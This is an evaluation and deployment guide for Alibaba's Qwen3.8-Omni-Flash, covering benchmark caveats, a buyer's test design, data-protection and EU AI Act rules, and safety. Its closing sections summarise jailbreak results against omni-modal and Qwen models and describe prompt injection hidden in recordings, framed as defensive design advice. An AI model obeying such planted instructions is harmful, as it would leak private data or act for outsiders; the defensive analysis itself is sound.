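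At least five of the 18 audiovisual benchmarks share authors with Qwen's papers on omni models, and four of those five appeared in the same month as the model. The new model leads Gemini by an average of about 12 points on these five tests and trails by about 1.5 on the other 13. Developers tend to write tests for the abilities they are working on, so a team will usually do well on its own tests even if the tests are fair. I'd give the other 13 more weight in a comparison with Gemini.

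The improvement over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus doesn't depend on those five tests. It averages almost 10 points on the other 13.

Tools can change the ranking. The team ran three of the video tests again with Qwen Code, a coding agent that lets the model plan, retrieve parts of the video and check them. The scores were:

| Model and method | LVOmniBench | OmniVideoBench | Video-MME-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
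| Qwen, direct | 63.3 | 63.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen, with tools | 73.6 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| Gemini, direct | 70.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemini, with tools | 70.7 | 70.1 | 72.7 |

On OmniVideoBench, the agent used 79,117 tokens per question, compared with 145,736 when the model received the whole video at once. This supports the advice to find the right passage first and then examine it closely. The team did not measure time or cost, and an agent that makes many requests can be slower even if it uses fewer tokens.

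Adding sound no longer seems to weaken the model's text skills. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored higher than the text-and-vision model Qwen3.8-Flash on six of nine tests of coding, office work and general knowledge, and the average difference was only 0.3 points. In the previous generation, the omni model scored lower on almost every text test.

### What the agent benchmarks measure

**WildClawBench-MM** is Alibaba's name for the tasks in *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) that include images, video or audio. The full benchmark has 60 tasks that an agent must carry out from start to finish in a working computer environment. *SkillClaw* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists examples such as scheduling, academic search, making notes from a video and designing a poster. Alibaba's subset excludes the social interaction and safety categories, which are entirely text.

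Some of the remaining tasks, such as debugging an image segmentation program, may need little or no listening. The score therefore covers a broader range of tasks than "audiovisual agent" suggests.

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 71.0, compared with 58.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34.5 for the older model. Each task is worth at least 1.7 points in the full benchmark and more in the subset, whose size Alibaba doesn't give. If the subset has 30 tasks, chance could plausibly explain the 12-point lead over Gemini, but it is unlikely to explain the 36.5-point gain over the older model.

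**UniClawBench** also tests agents on practical tasks, with a stricter separation between the agent and the marking. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the agent sees only a request in ordinary language, while a supervisor model also sees a hidden marking guide. A simulated user can send follow-up messages. The standard template allows up to two of these and sets a 20-minute limit and a success threshold of 0.90, which an agent that does 85% of the job would miss.

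Alibaba doesn't specify whether its 69.6 is the share of tasks the model passed or an average score. That result is close to the older model's 67.1 and Gemini's 69.0. The launch coverage gave the gain in points for the other two agent tests but only the final score for this one, which hid how small the improvement was.

**AgenticVBench** is the most useful of the three for anyone who wants finished videos. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, who work at the company Philo Labs, built 100 tasks with 20 experts from the video industry. A person would need between half an hour and a week for each. There are four kinds:

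| Kind | Tasks | The job | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 18 | Pick the clips that match a storyboard | Share of correct clips, adjusted for guessing |
| Repair | 18 | Find and fix a fault in a video | From 0 for the broken video to 1 for the reference |
| Sequencing | 28 | Put shuffled clips in order | Three measures of order, multiplied together |
| Repurpose | 36 | Turn a long video into a trailer, recap or similar | About 30 yes-or-no checks |

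The scores are not percentages of usable videos. In Assembly, the agent chooses among three clips for each place in the storyboard. If $r$ is the share it gets right, the score is

$$\frac{r - 1/3}{1 - 1/3}$$

so three correct clips out of four earn 0.63, and random choices average zero. In Sequencing, an agent with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 on the three measures gets only $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.28$.

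In May, the best combination of model and harness reached about 31%, while human experts scored 81% in Assembly and 95% in Repurpose. By September, Alibaba was reporting 45.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 36.8 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and 14.5 for Qwen's older model. So the new Qwen model is much better than the old one and probably better than anything Cao and colleagues tested in the spring, but still well below a professional editor.

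Cao and colleagues describe failures that are familiar from long recordings. In Repurpose, 83% of failures came from losing information over a long task. Agents often used up their allowance transcribing the source or looking at frames and never assembled the video. In Repair, 65% were timing errors, and the agent typically made cuts 15 to more than 100 seconds away from the right place.

The harness can affect scores as much as the model does. GPT-5.5 scored 38 on Assembly in OpenAI's Codex and 18 in the open-source OpenClaw. Alibaba ran every model on AgenticVBench and WildClawBench-MM in Claude Code. That gave them all the same harness, but Gemini might do better in Google's own, and a team that uses a different harness should expect different results. Alibaba also doesn't say in the notes to the scores whether the agents had Qwen-MM-Plugins installed.

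Alibaba's last agent test, OmniGAIA, involves web search. The new model scored 74.0 there, the older one 57.2 and Gemini 78.6.

Higher video-quality scores did not necessarily mean more complete delivery in *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which gave 48 agent configurations five briefs for short dramas, 240 runs in all. Some videos had missing episodes, repeated footage or static filler. A reviewer should therefore check that a video includes everything in the brief before judging how good it looks.

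### How much of the gain comes from thinking

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has no thinking mode, so the fairest comparison would be with the new model's thinking turned off, but the technical report doesn't include one. The closest substitute is Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, which doesn't use thinking and was run by the team on some of the same tests.

On six tests of audiovisual interaction, the older model averaged 53.6, the Realtime model 70.9 and the file model 74.3. If the Realtime model performs about as well as the file model would without thinking, about five-sixths of the file model's gain over the older model would have come without thinking. The comparison is imperfect because the team tuned the Realtime model separately for conversation.

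Thinking probably matters more for agent tasks and difficult reasoning, which need planning. But the team also trained the new model on long tasks in working software environments and rewarded it for the outcome, so the older model would probably still be behind even if it could think. Nobody can tell by how much from the published scores.

On the two tests that use only spoken requests, the Realtime model scored lower than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (72.5 against 75.7 on WildSpeech, and 88.8 against 92.9 on VoiceBench). Its replies also start later than the theoretical delays published for the previous generation would suggest. When the team measured delays through the API, the first sound came about a second after the end of an audio question and 1.2 to 1.35 seconds after one with video. These times exclude the wait for silence, so with an 800-millisecond wait a user would hear the reply after nearly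 two seconds.

### Outside evidence and newer rivals

One search of research papers posted since the launch found no outside test of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The best places to look for newer results are the benchmarks' leaderboards and the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Alibaba's numbers have some indirect support. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long audio in many languages, reports 73.40% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60.92% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Alibaba reports 73.43% and 61.00%, so at least on this test it did not understate either model's score to make its new model look better. It reports 72.60% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, almost level with Gemini.

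The paper also separates questions about what people said from questions about how things sounded. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 79% of the first type right and 55% of the second, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus got 67% and 42%. An overall score can hide this weakness, so someone who needs a model to judge tone or background noise should test that separately.

Google has since released Gemini 4, which is missing from Alibaba's comparison. The model was close to Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, but that is weak evidence of how it compares with Google's current models. A buyer who tests it should include a current rival.

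### Running a test on 50 to 100 recordings

A small test on the buyer's own material can answer most of what the benchmarks leave open. For a company that wants meeting minutes, it could work like this:

1. Draw 100 meetings at random from the past few months, plus 15 more for trying out prompts. Choosing by hand tends to leave out the bad microphones and the people who talk over each other. Ten clips from one meeting don't count as ten recordings, because they share the same voices and room.
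2. Have two people write down the correct decisions, deadlines and names before anyone sees a model's output. They should also agree on what makes a result unacceptable, such as a wrong deadline, a promise given to the wrong person or an invented decision.
3. Adjust the prompts for every system on the 15 extra meetings, then leave them alone.
4. Run the 100 meetings through Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with thinking on, the same model with thinking off, a current rival, and a chain of a speech recogniser and a text model. The chain should get the slides too, or it will lose for a reason that is easy to fix.
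5. Remove the systems' names and have a reviewer accept or reject each result.
6. Repeat 20 of the meetings three times to see how much the results vary.

Results should be judged on the first attempt, because a company that can't tell which of three drafts is right gets little benefit from the extra two. Some benchmarks count a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, and this can change the ranking. On ClawEval-MM, a test of visual agents, Qwen3.8-Flash passed more tasks than the omni model by that rule (64.4% against 60.4%) but had a lower average score (60.4 against 61.9).

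The price of the model is often a small part of the total cost. Suppose that checking a result costs 10 yuan of somebody's time and repairing a rejected one costs 50. With invented prices and acceptance rates, 100 meetings would cost:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | 20 yuan | 200 yuan |
| Checking 100 results | 1,000 yuan | 1,000 yuan |
| Accepted at first attempt | 84 | 90 |
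| Repairing the rest | 800 yuan | 500 yuan |
| Cost per acceptable result | 18.20 yuan | 17.00 yuan |

Model B's price is ten times as high, but it is still cheaper to use. If nobody checks the results, the comparison has to include the cost of undetected errors, which may be much higher.

A test of this size leaves considerable uncertainty. If the reviewer accepts 80 of 100 results, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If the reviewer accepts 40 of 50, it runs from about 67% to 89%. Either test is large enough to distinguish a model that usually works from one that often fails, but too small to distinguish an 80% acceptance rate from 85%.

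Comparing two systems on the same recordings is more sensitive than using separate sets, because only the recordings where their results differ matter. Suppose both systems succeed on 70 meetings and both fail on 8. Of the other 22, Qwen alone succeeds on 14 and the rival alone on 8. Qwen leads by 84 to 78, but if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would still happen about 29% of the time. For a split of 17 to 5, the figure is about 2%. With a 14 to 8 split, the buyer can test more meetings or choose the system that costs less per acceptable result.

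## Privacy, legal and safety checks before deployment

Some uses of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash are illegal no matter how accurate the model is. For example, an employer in the EU may not use it to judge from people's voices whether they are annoyed in meetings.

### Where the recordings go

According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, the service stores requests and results in the region the customer chooses, but the deployment scope determines where the model processes them. The entries for Beijing and Singapore below come from an older version of this guidance, Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026):

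| Region, where Alibaba stores the data | Where processing may happen |
|---|---|
| Beijing | Mainland China |
| Singapore | Anywhere except mainland China |
| Frankfurt | Anywhere, or only the EU |
| Tokyo | Anywhere, or only Japan |
| Hong Kong | Anywhere, or only Hong Kong |
| Virginia | Anywhere, or only the United States |

The omni model has only the "Global" scope in Frankfurt, so Alibaba could store a recording in Germany and process it on another continent. The older guidance excludes mainland China from the Singapore scope but not from the Global scope. A Frankfurt customer should therefore assume that processing in mainland China is possible unless Alibaba rules it out in writing.

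The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Encrypting data in transit and storing it in Frankfurt don't remove these restrictions. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that European users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed it remotely. Alibaba Cloud makes customers responsible for ensuring that cross-border processing is legal.

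### How long Alibaba keeps them

Alibaba sells its models through both Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio and Qwen Cloud, and the two describe storage differently. Qwen Cloud processes ordinary API requests in memory and keeps no inputs or outputs in permanent storage after it returns the answer, though it keeps token counts, times and request numbers for billing. Alibaba Cloud says it stores both the request and the result in the chosen region, but does not say for how long. A customer who needs guaranteed immediate deletion should get that guarantee in writing for the platform and account they will use.

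The Responses API stores data for seven days, so Qwen Cloud advises against linking turns that contain highly sensitive data. A program can delete a response sooner by its identifier, but only if the response was created with `store` set to true, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Delete a response*. For a confidential board meeting, it is simpler to use Chat Completions and keep the history on the company's own computers. Cached material stays in temporary memory until the cache expires.

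Copies of recordings and other files outside the model service are easy to forget. Anyone with the web address of an unprotected recording can download it. A link that expires after an hour or so reduces this risk. Qwen-MM-Plugins uses temporary cloud storage for large files, which needs a separate check to confirm that the files are deleted.

### What the terms say about using the data

In its customer agreement of 27 August, Qwen Cloud (2026) promises not to use customers' inputs or outputs to develop or improve its models without separate consent. Alibaba Cloud's *Service Agreements* contains a similar commitment for API calls on its Chinese platform.

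The free trial features have weaker protection. Under Qwen Cloud's terms for "Try AI", everything a user submits counts as non-confidential, and users promise not to submit confidential material. Alibaba Cloud collects what people enter in Model Studio trials and asks them to leave out personal information. An employee who uses a real customer call in one of these trials could breach the company's duties. A staged recording with actors is safer for a first test, and tests on real meetings should use the paid API after the company has dealt with consent.

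Several other clauses in Qwen Cloud's agreement affect what a customer can do with the results:

- Customers may not use the model's output to train or develop products that compete with Alibaba's. A company that wants to train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts, much as Alibaba did in its Sichuan dialect experiment, should ask whether this counts as competing.
- Customers may not use output as a basis for medical, legal, business or financial decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out acting on meeting minutes, so its main purpose is probably to leave responsibility for errors with the customer.
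- Alibaba limits its total liability to the customer's fees for the calendar year, $100 or the amount in a service-level agreement, whichever is greatest. Sending 1,000 hours of video costs only about $20, so a customer who spent no more than that might be able to claim just $100 after a serious leak.
- Alibaba can disclose customer content in response to lawful government requests.

A customer's billing address determines which Alibaba company they contract with. Customers in the European Economic Area contract with a Dutch subsidiary, and those in the UK with an English one. European customers should also check Qwen Cloud's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which applies when data protection law requires it and Alibaba processes personal data on the customer's behalf.

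### Consent from the people in the recording

By using the service, customers confirm to Qwen Cloud that they have the necessary consents from the people in their data. If one of those people sues Alibaba over a recording, the customer has to cover the costs.

The first check is whether there is permission to record. In California and several other US states, everyone in a confidential call must agree to the recording, and in Germany it is a crime to secretly record a private conversation. People who agreed to a recording for absent colleagues may not have agreed to let an outside AI service analyse it. A useful notice states the purpose, the provider, the countries involved and the deletion date.

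Employees' consent often isn't enough under the GDPR, because they may feel unable to refuse. An employer usually needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on staff, and in some countries it must also involve a works council. The arrangement is easier to defend if a person takes the minutes when someone objects.

Under the GDPR, an ordinary recording of a person's voice or face is personal data, and it becomes specially protected biometric data when somebody uses technical means to identify the person from it. A transcript of one meeting with "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" is therefore less risky than an archive in which software recognises the same person across hundreds of recordings. If the company already has the attendance list, it can match names to speakers by hand and avoid building a collection of voice profiles.

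Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In December 2025, a plaintiff in Illinois sued the meeting-notes company Fireflies.AI, alleging that it collected voiceprints from people who had never signed up for its service. It is unclear whether a court would treat an omni-modal model's internal audio tokens as a voiceprint, so a company with participants in Illinois needs legal advice before labelling speakers.

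Chinese law treats biometric information as sensitive personal information. A company that relies on consent to process it must get consent specifically for that purpose, separate from agreement to its general terms.

### Emotion labels under the EU AI Act

In Alibaba's customer-call example, the model returns an emotion such as "anxious", which it infers partly from intonation and pace. The EU AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

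In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, but not from written text. The Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's and doesn't require the data to identify anyone, so an anonymous caller's voice can count. These examples show how the rules apply:

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
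|---|---|
| Scoring how annoyed employees sound in meetings | Banned |
| Judging from students' faces whether they are bored in class | Banned |
| Inferring a customer's emotion from their voice | Allowed with notice; high-risk |
| Finding complaints in a written transcript | Outside the emotion recognition rules |
| Noting that somebody smiles or raises their voice | Not emotion recognition, unless used to infer an emotion |

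The exceptions are narrow. The Commission limits "safety" to protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify, and neither does general monitoring of stress at work. Under the Act, physical states such as pain and fatigue aren't emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects a tired driver, though other rules may.

In the recorded project meeting, the model may report that a colleague groaned when the presenter said "this figure is wrong", but it may not infer from the groan that the colleague was frustrated. Alibaba's recommended prompt for descriptions helps because it instructs the model to describe a smile without inferring happiness. But the `omni-memory` plugin records how people said things, so an employer should check the plugin's records for emotional judgments.

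Customer calls contain both the customer's and an employee's voice. Sending only the customer's channel prevents the model from labelling the employee's emotions. But a company that uses customers' anger scores to rate its staff may still be running a high-risk system for evaluating workers. Many call centres would find it easier to drop the `emotion` field and look for complaints in the transcript. A separate text model should search the transcript, because nobody can confirm that tone of voice didn't affect an omni-modal model's answer.

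The Act classes legal uses of emotion recognition as high-risk. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices.

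From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will have to manage the system's risks, document its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment. The company using the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee it. A company that turns a general-purpose model into an emotion recognition system can become the provider of that system and take on all these provider duties. It would then need evidence about the model that Alibaba may not have published.

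The duty to inform people came earlier, in August 2026. A company that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. A company that builds a voice assistant on Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime must also make sure callers know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if they use the system's output in the EU.

Alibaba Group's *Model Governance* requires a qualified professional to review output before it informs high-risk decisions in areas such as healthcare, law and finance. Alibaba also tells customers to avoid uses in official law enforcement, predictive policing and surveillance unless it explicitly permits them.

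### Labelling synthetic media

The labelling rules become relevant when an agent uses Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash to produce video or speech. The EU and China both require a label that people can notice and one that software can read, though they divide the work differently:

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | The provider of the generator adds it | The service provider adds it to the file's metadata |
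| Notice to the audience | Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake discloses it | The service adds a visible or audible label, and people who post the content declare it |
| In force | From August 2026, with extra time for some existing generators | From 1 September 2025 |

In the EU, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A video in which a real manager appears to speak fluent Spanish would usually qualify. If a work is evidently artistic or fictional, such as a music video, the required deepfake notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. Ordinary meeting minutes for internal use don't need a deepfake notice.

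If an agent joins several generated clips with FFmpeg, the new file may lose the labels stored in the originals' metadata, so the harness should add the required labels to the finished file and check that they are present. China's rules prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding these labels. Qwen Cloud's agreement also makes customers responsible for any labels the law requires.

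### Consent for cloned voices

In Model Studio's free trials, Alibaba Cloud lets users clone only their own voice and use the clone only to evaluate the model. It deletes the original recording after cloning. Paying customers are responsible for making sure they have the speaker's permission.

Since January 2023, China has required services for editing voices or faces to prompt users to inform the person whose voice or face is being edited and get their separate consent. Holding rights in a recording doesn't replace the speaker's permission. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies used her recordings to make and sell an AI voice without her permission, even though one of them owned the copyright in the recordings.

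A consent form for voice cloning should state what the cloned voice may be used to say, in which languages and products, for how long, and what happens if the person leaves the company or changes their mind. The company also needs a way to delete the cloned voice, because deleting the original clip doesn't disable it. Translation that keeps the speaker's voice needs the same permission, since it produces words the person never spoke.

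The main danger of misuse is fraud. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of the six voice-cloning products it examined had no meaningful check that the speaker had consented to the cloning. A company that clones its managers' voices should restrict who can use them, log every use, and never accept a voice alone as approval for a payment.

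### What is known about the model's safety

Alibaba does not appear to have published a system card (a document describing a model's risks and the tests behind the developer's safety decisions) for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. No safety scores specific to the model seem to be public. The benchmarks Alibaba promoted at launch measure ability, and the subset of WildClawBench it used leaves out the benchmark's safety tasks.

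Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan* (2026), a more general document, lists broad sources of training data, including public web material, partner data and synthetic data, but it predates the model's release by eight months. Qwen Cloud has an ISO 27001 certificate and independent SOC 2 reports, including one for its generative AI platform. These audits are useful evidence of how Alibaba protects data, but not of whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

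Independent tests of related models give reasons for caution:

- ***Omni-SafetyBench*** (2025) tested ten omni-modal models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, with harmful requests in 24 combinations of text, pictures, video and sound. Only three models scored above 0.6 out of 1 both for safety and for consistency across formats. Some scored as low as 0.14 in particular formats, and safeguards were weakest when sound and pictures came together.
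- **Cisco** tested eight open-weights text models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025). Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded about 86% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 73 percentage points more often than attacks in a single message.
- ***Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs*** (2025) reported that attacks through audio succeeded 66% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate safety model that examined the sound and the text together reduced this to 20%.

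These results come from older models, so they don't give a failure rate for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, but they show that testing safety with only single typed questions misses much of the risk. The hosted service may be safer than the model alone, because Qwen Cloud automatically screens inputs and outputs for harmful or illegal content. That screening could also block legitimate recordings, such as a call in which a customer reports a threat.

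A deployer can test the model and the screening together by submitting the same set of requests that the product should refuse as typed text, speech, pictures and video, with some of them late in a long conversation. A second set should contain legitimate but sensitive recordings, to measure how often the service refuses useful work. Even if 300 harmful requests all fail, about 1% of similar requests could still succeed, which would matter for a public service with thousands of users a day.

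### Instructions hidden in recordings

Words or signals in a recording can make a model follow someone else's instructions. The model receives the request and the recording as one sequence of tokens, so it has no completely reliable way to separate commands from material it should only analyse. These instructions could come from a supplier's video or a customer's voicemail as well as a web page, and people watching or listening may not notice anything unusual.

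Telling the model in the prompt to ignore such instructions helps, but it isn't a security boundary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate this kind of attack. It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and design the system to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

Simon Willison warns that an agent is particularly dangerous when it can read private data, takes in material from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these makes the data much harder to steal. For the project meeting, one model with no tools could analyse the supplier's video and return a fixed set of fields. Ordinary software would then check the fields before passing them to the agent that can open the calendar. The text in those fields still comes from the supplier's video, so the second agent shouldn't treat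 it as trusted instructions.

Narrow permissions limit the remaining damage. An agent that proposes meeting times needs to see when people are free, but it doesn't need access to their email. For production, Alibaba Cloud recommends a workspace-specific web address, which restricts requests to that workspace. Giving each project its own workspace and key prevents a compromised agent in one project from exposing the others. The keys belong in the harness, where the model can't read or repeat them.

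Human approval of hard-to-reverse steps is a safeguard only if the approval screen shows the actual recipient, amount and attachment from the tool request. If it shows only the model's summary, a misled model could describe a harmful action as routine. Asking for approval of too many trivial steps is also a risk, because people start approving requests without reading them.

The harness should log each tool request, the permission check, the person's decision, the result, and an identifier for the recording that prompted the request. The agent must not be able to change these logs. Full transcripts in the logs would create another store of private conversations, so it is usually better to log identifiers and times, and keep the recordings under their own access and deletion rules. Someone on duty needs the authority to revoke the agent's keys at once, and should practise doing it before the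 agent handles real calls.
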